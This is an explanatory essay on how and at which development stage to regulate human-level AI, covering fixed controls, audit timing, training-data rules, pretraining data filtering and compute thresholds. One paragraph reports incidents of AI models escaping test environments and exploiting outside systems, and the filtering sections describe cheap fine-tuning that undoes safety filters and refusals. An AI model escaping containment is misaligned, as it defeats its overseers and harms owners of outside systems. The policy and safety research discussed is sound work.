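# Regulating AI that performs at human level: the limits of fixed controls, and the stage of development at which rules should apply

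## What fixed controls are, and the stages at which AI can be regulated

Safety regulations are rules governments use to try to keep products, workplaces and services from hurting people. Much of this regulation relies on approval at a fixed point. An aviation authority examines the design of a new airliner, reviews the tests and issues a certificate. The manufacturer can then build hundreds of aircraft to that design, but must go back to the authority before making a major change. The method works because the design changes little after approval, so the aircraft passengers board ten years later is nearly the same as the one the inspectors examined.

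Artificial intelligence (AI) systems fit this method badly because an approval covers one version of a system, and that version may no longer be in use by the time something goes wrong. Suppose an authority approves an AI tool that answers questions from a bank's customers. Within months, the developer may retrain the underlying model, and the bank may rewrite the prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every question. Someone may then connect the tool to the payment system, so that it moves money instead of giving advice. None of these changes looks much like a product launch. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, adds in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, published in The Regulatory Review, that what people call "an" algorithm is often many algorithms working together, and that developers keep replacing them.

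### Three styles of rule

Controls-based regulation requires specified safeguards, tests, licences or permits, which someone checks at a fixed point. For example, *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires a car's main brakes to be worked by a foot control, so a car without one fails no matter how well it stops.

Performance-based regulation sets a result and leaves the method to the regulated party. The same standard also includes a rule of this kind, which requires a car with cold brakes to stop within 70 metres from 100 km/h. The test crew makes six attempts, and the car passes if at least one meets the limit.

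Management-based regulation requires a company to plan for, monitor and manage its own risks under outside inspection. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, trace one example to the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people. In 1992 the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, told firms that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals to work out what could go wrong in each process, write procedures to reduce the danger, and make sure staff follow them. The firms choose these procedures themselves. OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* also requires them to keep written procedures for managing changes to their chemicals, technology and equipment. This last duty matters for AI because it makes firms treat change as a normal part of running a plant.

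A recent US proposal shows that rules about parts can date sooner than rules about results. In June 2026 the road safety regulator proposed to drop the requirement for a foot-operated brake control in vehicles that no human will ever drive. It promises in its press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, to keep the stopping distances. But even a performance rule can contain old assumptions about technology in its measuring procedure. Ganesh Shete, a vehicle safety specialist writing in Automotive Testing Technology International, points out that the standard measures stopping distance from the moment force reaches the brake control, and that test crews have relied on a sensor fixed to the pedal. The industry has no agreed electronic equivalent of a panic stop for vehicles without a pedal, and the regulator proposes to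 accept each manufacturer's own specification.

*Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (Coglianese, 2019), which presents a study by a committee Coglianese sat on, describes the weaknesses of each style. Rules that prescribe a particular action are easy to follow and enforce but may leave firms no room to change. Performance rules can be hard to monitor and can encourage firms to design for the test. Management rules require new skills from both firms and inspectors, and inspectors may struggle to keep firms motivated. The paper adds a fourth style, the general duty, such as an order to keep a workplace free of recognised hazards. Penalties under a general duty usually follow the harm, so it may prevent less, but it works as a backstop to the other styles. In all four of the committee's case studies, on pipelines and offshore drilling, regulators used every style at once.

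Performance standards for AI also lack a general measure comparable to a stopping distance. The Regulatory Review essay observes that standard-setting bodies have mostly asked for algorithms to be "fair", "safe" or "explainable", and nobody has yet defined those words in a way that lets an inspector measure them across all the uses of an algorithm.

### The development chain

After choosing a style of rule, regulators still have to decide at which stage to apply it. The development chain of a large general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has roughly eight stages.

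The first stage is data collection. The developer, often with outside suppliers, gathers text, images and computer code from websites, books and licensed archives. A regulator could inspect the list of sources, the licences and the filters that screen material out. Nearly everything can still be changed at this stage. It is easy to leave a document out now, but hard to remove its influence once a model has been trained on it.

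In pretraining, the developer runs these data through a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A program adjusts the numbers until the network predicts the next piece of text well. This can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so chip makers and cloud companies are also involved. An outsider with access to their records could see how many chips and how much electricity the work used, as well as the training compute, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations. It is much harder, even for the developer, to tell what the finished model will be able to do. The developer can stop the run or change the mix of data partway through, but starting again is expensive.

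Post-training turns the text predictor into a usable assistant. The developer trains the model further on worked examples, on people's ratings of its answers, and on tasks that a program can score. At this stage a regulator could read the developer's written account of how the model should behave and compare it with the training material. The model's behaviour is still fairly easy to alter, and developers may repeat the stage many times.

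Testing comes next, though in practice it overlaps with post-training. The developer's staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, measure what the model can do and try to elicit harmful behaviour. A regulator with access could rerun the tests or devise new ones. If the results are bad, the developer can retrain the model, add safeguards around it or shelve it.

Many companies then use the model internally, for instance to work on their own software, before the public has access. This stage is called internal deployment. There are no customers to complain and no product to buy and examine, so a regulator sees only what the company chooses or is required to report. The company can switch the model off at any time.

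A developer can release a model in one of two ways. It can keep the model on its own servers and sell access, which lets it change or withdraw the model at will. Or it can publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, but then it cannot recall the copies. After either kind of release, a regulator can examine the model from outside and read whatever documents the developer has published.

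Once a model is in use, the main actors are the businesses and individuals who write the prompts, connect the model to databases and email, and decide how far to rely on its answers. This is the only stage at which a regulator can observe real outcomes, such as refused loans, wrong diagnoses and complaints. A business can change its prompts, permissions and human checks, but often has no control over the model itself.

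Later updates repeat part of the process, such as when the developer swaps in a new model under the same product name or a customer adds a new tool. Some systems also change without anyone deciding to change them. Brookings' *A typology of the machine learning value chain* gives the example of voice recognition in Amazon's Alexa, which adapts to speakers' voices. A regulator could compare versions if someone has kept the old one.

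The chain also runs through several companies, which often know little about each other's work. Brookings notes that a client who can use a model only through the developer's servers can do little more than send in questions and look at the answers, while the developer has little idea what the client does with them. A regulator's legal powers may also reach one company but not the next. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has some authority to investigate an employer that uses an algorithm in hiring, but cannot directly investigate the vendor that sold it. A government can place the duties on the last company in the chain and let it pass them back by contract, or it can assign each company separate duties based on what that company can do.

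*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) classifies interventions by actor instead of by stage, from chip designers through cloud providers, data suppliers and model developers to end users. It says that interventions get blunter the further upstream they are. That seems right, because a restriction on a training run affects every later use of the model, harmless or not, whereas a restriction on automated hiring affects only hiring.

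### When a rule applies and when someone checks it

A regulator must decide which stage a rule is about and at which stage someone checks compliance. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) calls these decisions rule timing and scrutiny timing, and groups the stages into three periods: before training, between training and deployment, and after deployment.

A ban on using race as an input to a credit model is a rule about the period before training. The regulator could check compliance then, as a condition of a licence. It could instead have an assessor review the documents after training but before deployment, or wait until loan records show a racial gap and then send investigators to find out what went into the model. A check can come during or after the stage a rule is about, but not before it, so six of the nine possible combinations of rule stage and checking stage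 are workable.

The three economists and lawyers are most interested in the middle period, after a model is trained and before it is used. A bank cannot write down in full how a human loan officer will decide next year's applications, so the law can only set broad restrictions beforehand and judge the results afterwards. A trained model, however, can be tested on a thousand invented applications before it decides a real one.

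They use a small invented example to measure what this is worth. A lender chooses between a risky lending rule, which gives credit to many borrowers, and a conservative one, which gives it only to very safe borrowers. There is also a third option, which neither the lender nor the regulator wants. Economic conditions may be good or bad. The lender prefers the risky rule in both cases because it earns 6 rather than 4 in good conditions and 2 rather than 1 in bad. The regulator also cares about borrowers who cannot repay, so it values the risky rule at 5 in good conditions and −1 in bad, and the conservative rule at 2 in both.

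Before choosing, the lender sees its training data. The data look promising three times in four, and good times then follow with probability two thirds. The other one time in four, the data show that bad times are certain. Both sides want the risky rule when the data are promising, but only the lender wants it when they are bad. The table gives the average results, where *c* is the cost of an audit.

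| Regime | Lender's choice | Value to regulator | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | Always risky | 2 | 4 |
| Ban on the risky rule, before training | Always conservative | 2 | 2.5 |
| Heavy penalty for bad outcomes, after deployment | Always conservative | 2 | 2.5 |
| Audit of the choice, before deployment | Follows the data | 2.75 − *c* | 3.75 |
| Audit of the choice, only after a bad outcome | Follows the data | 2.75 − *c*/4 | 3.75 |

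The ban gains the regulator nothing on average, because it prevents good risks along with bad ones. The heavy penalty has the same result, because the lender cannot control the economy and so plays safe even when its data look promising. An audit before deployment does better than either if it costs less than 0.75. The least expensive option is a requirement on the lender's choice that the regulator enforces only when the risky rule has met bad times. That happens one time in four, and the threat of enforcement is enough to make the lender comply.

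The example makes audits look somewhat better than they are. Gillis and colleagues concede that a milder penalty, which reduces the lender's profit to zero, would lead the lender to choose correctly here without an audit. On their numbers, though, a lender that had chosen reasonably would still lose its profit a quarter of the time through bad luck, and they show that this penalty can fail when bad data still leave some chance of good times. They also assume that the auditor can tell one lending rule from another. Real models are too complex to read line by line, so an auditor works from a simplified description, and the audit is useless if that description doesn't distinguish risky rules from conservative ones.

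For present-day AI, the most doubtful assumption is that the lender trains and deploys only once, so that the rule the auditor examined is the rule borrowers face. If a model changes every few months, each new version needs an audit between training and deployment, and the regulator must pay *c* each time or rely on an outdated audit. Waiting for a bad outcome saves money only if society can tolerate the harm and the records still show which version caused it.

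### Human-level performance

Human-level performance means doing a given task at least as well as a competent person. A system may reach this level in summarising contracts but not in negotiating them, so calling a model "human-level" is vague unless one names the task, the conditions and the people it is compared with. The standard is lower than the best expert's performance and higher than that of a randomly chosen member of the public.

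The idea matters to law because such a system does work that society has controlled by licensing, supervising and suing the people who do it. A doctor must pass examinations before treating anyone, works under senior colleagues for years, and can be sued for negligence. Product rules developed separately, for things that did not exercise judgement. With cars, brake standards cover whether the vehicle stops when the driver presses the pedal, while the driving test covers whether the driver presses it in time. A driverless car has to do both, but the revised brake standard would still cover only whether the brakes work, according to Automotive Testing Technology International. NHTSA is developing separate requirements for how automated vehicles perform in real driving.

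A model that matches people at many tasks is also harder to regulate because its abilities are so broad. An inspector can list the functions of a single-purpose machine and test each one. No such list exists for a human-level model, and its customers will find uses that the developer never considered. Society has long faced the same problem with people, and it licenses doctors without testing everything they might ever do. It is less clear whether this approach would work for software, because a developer can replace a model overnight with a different one under the same name and licence.

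### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

The Collingridge dilemma explains why it is hard to choose the stage at which to regulate AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a young technology but cannot foresee its effects, and that by the time the effects are plain, changing it has become slow and expensive. Every large model presents the same problem on a smaller scale. During data collection, the developer can change almost anything, but a regulator can learn very little about eventual harm. Once millions of people use the model, harm is generally easier to observe, but the model is harder to change.

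The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Even a regulator with perfect foresight would face it, because drafting, consultation and litigation take time. The US brake standard dates from 1995, and the proposal to exempt driverless vehicles from its pedal requirement came 31 years later, whereas AI models change within months.

People who accept all of this still disagree about where the rules should apply. Some would regulate the training data, before any model exists. Others would regulate the training run, where a compute threshold can single out the largest models for legal duties. Supporters of approval regulation want a regulator or authorised assessor to clear each model before release, much as an aviation authority clears an airliner. Others would leave models largely unregulated and apply rules to their use in banks, hospitals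 and workplaces. Advocates of entity-based regulation would place duties on the company, arguing that it outlasts its models. The alternative to all five is to hold an AI system to the standard of the competent person who would otherwise have done the job.

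## The case for regulating training data

Rules on training data cover what developers may collect, what they must check or remove, and what they must tell the public. The data stage is the earliest at which a rule can apply, and some harms are complete by the end of it. A developer that copies a pirated novel has made the copy even if the model never repeats a line of it. A company that gathers medical records without permission has violated the patients' privacy even if it never releases a product. Bias can also start at this stage. If loan officers unfairly turned away one group, a model trained on their decisions will learn to do the same.

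The strongest argument for regulating training data is that a model cannot easily reveal dangerous knowledge it never learned. During post-training, developers usually teach a model to refuse certain requests, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train the refusals away. Erasing the knowledge after training tends not to last either. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) lists several ways people have recovered "erased" material, including rephrasing the question and fine-tuning the model (a short round of further training), sometimes on unrelated text.

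### Duties to check and disclose

The most demanding rule on paper is Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act. It requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that score loan applicants, to record where the data came from, look for gaps and biases, and use data that are relevant and representative for the system's purpose. These requirements are not yet binding. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has moved the high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

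Article 53 of the Act already places a lighter duty on developers of general-purpose models, who must publish a summary of the training content using a template that the European Commission's AI Office issued in July 2025. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template's three parts: general facts about the developer and model, a list of data sources, and an account of how the developer dealt with copyright restrictions and illegal content. The duty began on 2 August 2025 and the AI Office could enforce it from a year later, though models already on the market have until August 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the Commission will not audit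 the content itself but will act on complaints and on alerts from a panel of experts.

The first results are poor. Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin graded 38 summaries for *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), mostly giving a C for transparency and C− to D for usefulness. Most companies disclosed that they used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but not which edition, so nobody can tell which pages they took. None named the websites it had crawled, although the template asks for them. The lab graded against its own reading of the law, and the AI Office may be more lenient. Still, an illustrator needs the missing details to find out whether a company took her work.

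California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it destroys trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not decide whether the law is constitutional. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, so the requirement remains in force for now.

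A more detailed law might be impossible to obey. Another California bill, AB 412, would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they used. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that the information this requires often does not exist. Copyright arises automatically when someone writes a blog post or takes a photograph, and there is no complete register of who owns what.

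### Orders to stop, and orders to delete

Data protection authorities can also intervene case by case. In March 2023 Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT there for about a month while it added privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data. In July 2024 Brazil's authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, then lifted the order the next month after Meta promised changes. Such orders take effect quickly, but they mostly govern what a company does next and leave existing models in place.

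An order to delete a model goes further than a fine, because it takes away what the company built with the data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Everalbum, a photo storage company that it accused of misleading users about face recognition. The company had to delete photos from closed accounts and the face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 the FTC obtained a similar order against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over data that its diet app had collected from children. Such orders also give other companies a reason to keep good records of where their data came from.

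Ordering a company to destroy a model suits small models that it can rebuild from clean data. The threat is much less credible against a large general-purpose model, because the court would be destroying the product of months of training over what may be a tiny fraction of the data. The court could instead order the developer to erase only the influence of that fraction, but erasure after training is unreliable. If the model is open-weight, no court order can get every copy deleted.

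### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

In the experiments so far, keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model looks better than erasing it later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They wanted the models to know little about biology that could help someone make a weapon. For safety, they tested this knowledge with related but fairly harmless questions. Their strictest filter dropped any document containing two or more terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main dataset. A gentler version used a second program to let harmless documents back in during the final phase of training. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

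The filtered models scored at about chance on the questions when they were not shown possible answers, and their general knowledge did not suffer. The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text they had removed. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text undid those other safeguards but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

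Filtering did not stop the models from answering well when they were given a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, prevented this, but no defence held when a model was both fine-tuned and given such passages. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with a search tool could find the same passages without the model. This point is reasonable for a weak model, but less so for one that can explain a technical paper to someone who could not understand it alone.

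In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens, rather than whole documents, from the training data. On medical text, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents only lowered performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing. Both methods worked better as models grew. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that slip through.

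A filter can, however, be cheap to undo. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences the way chatbots learn from text. Performance fell on viral proteins and barely changed on others, but fine-tuning the largest model restored its lost performance for about $80 in computing. The researchers estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had a suitable dataset.

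O'Brien and colleagues point out that the biology dataset they used belongs to a collection of datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 to make, and that gathering truly dangerous material could be harder still. Filtering training data therefore protects best where the removed knowledge is scarce or takes an expert to assemble. If anyone can download that knowledge, filtering it out delays misuse only briefly.

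Developers might make knowledge filtered out of the training data harder to recover by also training the model against it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) interrupted training at regular intervals to push the model away from predicting medical text correctly. At about a billion parameters, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring the model's predictions up to those of an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about twenty times as much text, but still only the length of fifteen or twenty novels. These figures are not directly comparable with those from *Deep Ignorance*, which tested a larger model on answering questions rather than predicting text.

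All these experiments used filtering to remove knowledge. Filtering seems much less effective against behaviour that needs no particular facts, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier work in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate.

### Why deleting an input may not delete its effect

Banning an input works only if the model cannot reconstruct it from the remaining inputs. Suppose a lender has records of 200 past applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B, all equally likely to repay. Its loan officers ignored which district applicants lived in, but approved 90 of the As and only 50 of the Bs. The law forbids using group membership, so the lender deletes that column and trains a model to predict approval from the applicant's district. Most As live in the north and most Bs in the south.

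| District | As approved | Bs approved | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 82% |
| South | 18 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 58% |

The lender now approves anyone whose predicted chance of approval is above 70%. Everyone in the north gets a loan and nobody in the south does, so 80% of As and 20% of Bs are approved. The gap is 60 percentage points, up from 40 under the officers. Deleting the group column helped Bs somewhat, since a model that could see it would have approved every A and no B, but they are still worse off than they were under the biased officers.

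Deleting the district as well helps only until the model finds another correlated variable. Suppose type of employer and choice of phone each predict an applicant's group correctly 80% of the time, independently of each other within each group. The two predictions will agree for 68% of applicants, and when they agree they will be correct 94% of the time. A real credit file may contain hundreds of variables. In an earlier draft of their chapter on regulating algorithms, Gillis and colleagues represent an input ban as a requirement that the lending rule depend only on the cleaned data. The lender may therefore still use any information left in that data that correlates with the trait.

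Supporters of data rules can reasonably answer that the fault lies in the officers' past decisions, which are part of the training data, and that a duty to examine the data for bias could expose it where a ban on using one column does not. But examiners must know who belongs to which group to compare how the groups were treated. A new Article 4a in the Digital Omnibus therefore lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the conditions: the use must be strictly necessary, the purpose must be one that other data cannot serve, and the developer must delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

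Language models can rebuild missing knowledge in a similar way. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from fragments quoted in English documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether models could assemble dangerous abilities from documents that each pass a filter.

### Auditing trillions of tokens

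The most obvious practical objection to regulating training data is its scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) describes a collection of web text with 240 trillion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 1.4 million years to finish it. Sampling works very well for measuring common things, such as the share of text in English, but poorly for finding rare ones. If one document in a million is dangerous, a random sample of 10,000 will include no dangerous documents 99% of the time.

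Regulators can check training data without reading it. They can inspect the program that filtered the data, and test it by feeding it planted documents and counting how many get through. They can also require developers to report how much data they removed, which model documentation often leaves out, according to *Open Technical Problems*. Tracing where documents came from is harder after they have been collected, so a duty to keep records has to begin at collection.

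Commercial pressure may work against such filters. In small-scale tests, Mohri and colleagues found that large enough models, trained for long enough, performed better when trained on raw web text than on text passed through any of five standard quality filters. These filters remove low-quality text rather than dangerous knowledge, so the result does not show that safety filtering harms a model. But it suggests that developers with plenty of computing power will want to discard less data, and that a regulator should not expect self-interest to lead them to filter.

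Synthetic data, which is text written by other models, makes provenance even harder to establish. A synthetic textbook may pass on what an older model learned from books that the developer had no right to use, with no trace of those books in the file. Similarly, distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, could bring back knowledge that the developer had filtered out. A disclosure rule can require the developer to name the model that wrote the text, but this helps only if that model's own sources are on record.

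Supporters of data rules have no good reply to the objection that filtering can't isolate general abilities. Planning, programming and persuasion do not come from any identifiable set of documents, and developers also improve these skills in post-training. A regulator could not filter out the ability to attack computer networks without losing much of the ability to defend them. Supporters can accept this and target narrow bodies of fact, but even then a filter takes knowledge away from vaccine researchers as well as from criminals. Rathi and Radford suggest that developers who keep their models on their own servers could offer the public a filtered version and give trusted users the full one. The dangerous model would still exist, and somebody would have to guard it and decide who may use it.

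## The case for regulating the training run

Developers can filter a narrow body of facts out of the training data, but not a general ability such as planning or programming. Some people therefore want regulators to monitor the training run itself and to know about the largest runs before they begin.

### Why chips are easier to govern than data or code

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares computing power with the other technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms. Datasets, code and trained models are files that anyone who has them can easily copy. Chips are physical objects, and a large training run needs so many of them, and so much electricity, that it is hard to hide. A seller can also refuse to supply chips, and a few companies dominate the key steps in making them, so a government has few firms to deal with.

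Sastry and colleagues discuss several measures a regulator could use: mandatory reports from cloud companies and developers, an international register of AI chips, physical limits on connecting chips, and a requirement that several parties consent to a risky training run. The nineteen authors disagree about which of these measures, if any, would be desirable. They warn that close monitoring could expose trade secrets and personal data, and that control over chips could concentrate power. They would not regulate small-scale computing.

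The case for regulating training also rests on timing, because once a run ends, a thief or a careless employee can copy the model. The campaign group PauseAI argues in *4 Levels of AI safety regulation* that the risk rises the later a rule applies. Rules on use depend on the good behaviour of potentially millions of people. Rules on release depend on far fewer, but they still allow a company to create a dangerous model, which could leak or cause an accident inside the laboratory. PauseAI would require a licence and proof of safety before large runs, and would cap their size.

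Recent accidents support part of this argument. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. A check at release would have come too late, and a check before training might also have failed, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Better isolation of the test computers might have been enough to prevent the incidents.

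Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, ask for much less than PauseAI does. They want regulators to use the size of a training run to identify which models deserve a closer look, and then to base the developer's obligations mostly on the results of later tests.

### How a compute threshold works

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. Training compute is the total number of operations in the run, not the speed of the computer. Heim and Koessler give the example of an NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed.

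A developer can estimate the training compute of a language model before training it, using the formula

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 comes from the work the computer does for each parameter on each token. It multiplies a number by the parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. It then works backwards through the network to find out how to adjust the parameter, which takes about four more.

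Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and below California's 10^26. At full speed, 16,000 A100s would need about twelve weeks to complete the training run. In practice, chips sit idle waiting for data much of the time, so the developer would need perhaps 40,000 to finish in the same time. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for these the estimate counts only the active ones.

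The formula covers pretraining, and lawmakers have to decide whether to count what comes after. Heim and Koessler advised against counting it in 2024, because fine-tuning then usually added about 1% to the total, and developers and their customers did it so often that measuring it each time seemed impractical. The recitals of the EU's law (the explanatory notes at the front) count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. These broader definitions have held up better, since developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning.

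### What a threshold triggers

| Rule | Threshold | What the developer must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Notify the government of current and planned training, report security measures, share results of tests that try to make the model misbehave | Revoked in January 2025 |
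| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report; companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks | In force |

The EU presumes that a model above its training threshold poses "systemic risk". The Commission can also put a less heavily trained model in this category if it judges the model equally capable (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). SB 53 is less strict. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, it sets no particular safety standard and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

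None of these rules forbids a training run, which fits Heim and Koessler's view of the compute threshold as an "initial filter". They call training compute a crude proxy for what a model can do and a cruder one for the harm it might cause. Some very large models will be harmless, and some small ones, such as a specialised model for designing toxins, may be dangerous. But a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, and its cloud provider can confirm the figure without seeing the data or code. Tests of a finished model give more information about risk, but they come later and cost more.

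Many false alarms are acceptable in a filter of this kind if the first consequence is a form to fill in, but far fewer are acceptable if the consequence is months of testing or the outright ban PauseAI proposes.

### Whether training compute still identifies capable models

The case for compute thresholds depends on a link between training compute and ability. Loss falls predictably as training compute rises, a relationship researchers call a scaling law, and models with lower loss tend to do better at useful work. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Researchers often convert loss into perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

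Each scaling law describes one method of training, and the methods keep improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match the 400-billion-parameter model a year later with about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds. The compute needed for an ability that first required 10^26 FLOP would fall below the EU's lower threshold in about 15 months. Heim and Koessler expected this kind of drift but thought it might be gradual, whereas a sixfold gain each year is fast compared with the pace of legislation.

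Small developers may not get the full benefit of more efficient training methods. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. The sixfold figure could therefore be right for the leading companies but overstate how quickly their abilities spread to everyone else.

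The most direct evidence against the 10^26 threshold comes from one of those companies. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure includes post-training, according to a clarification mentioned in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. California's definition of a frontier model is supposed to cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" (California Department of Technology, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*), but it would exclude most of the models that Anthropic, a leading company, released that year.

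The threshold may still catch the best models. Vladimir Nesov, commenting under the same forum post, notes that the disclosure does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models used more than 10^26. Nesov guesses that even with the newest methods, a developer would need about that much to match the first model in the company's Fable series. If these outsider's estimates are right, the threshold catches the top tier but misses a second tier not far behind. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer in California if it had trained one model above 10^26, but duties that apply to each frontier model would not cover its models below the threshold.

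Kaplan's figures also show how much ability developers can add after pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, a model trained to reason at length, yet GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149. The two companies measure loss on different text, and the index scores come from tests with different settings, so small gaps mean little. But a regulator who looked only at pretraining would probably have been more worried about GPT-4.5 than about o3.

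In early 2025, Caputo argued that governments were writing laws around ever larger pretraining runs just as the returns from them seemed to be shrinking. The prediction that progress in pretraining would stall now looks premature. According to Radar Digital, the evaluation organisation METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Measured gains in the models' abilities have not sped up to match, and researchers disagree about why. Caputo's worry about the law was still well founded, because a rule based on pretraining needs a stable relationship between pretraining and ability.

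### Computing at run time

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, so they use more computing power on each question. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, fewer than training on one, because the model no longer has to adjust its parameters. For the 400-billion-parameter model, a reply of 500 tokens takes about 4 × 10^14 operations. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of working, it uses about a hundred times as much computing power. The customer pays more and may get a much better answer, but the model's training compute stays the same, so its position relative to the threshold doesn't change.

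Giving a model several attempts at a problem also improves its chance of success. If a model solves a certain programming problem 5% of the time, and a separate program can recognise a correct solution, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. This works well for software and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and badly for tasks such as giving legal advice, where someone has to work out which of the 50 answers is right.

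Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more computing at run time. These numbers are illustrative, and the trade-off will vary by task, but the thresholds he reviews attach no duties to run-time computing. Customers can also improve a model by giving it tools and a lasting memory. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning took off. The timing alone doesn't show how much of this was due to run-time computing and how much to better training.

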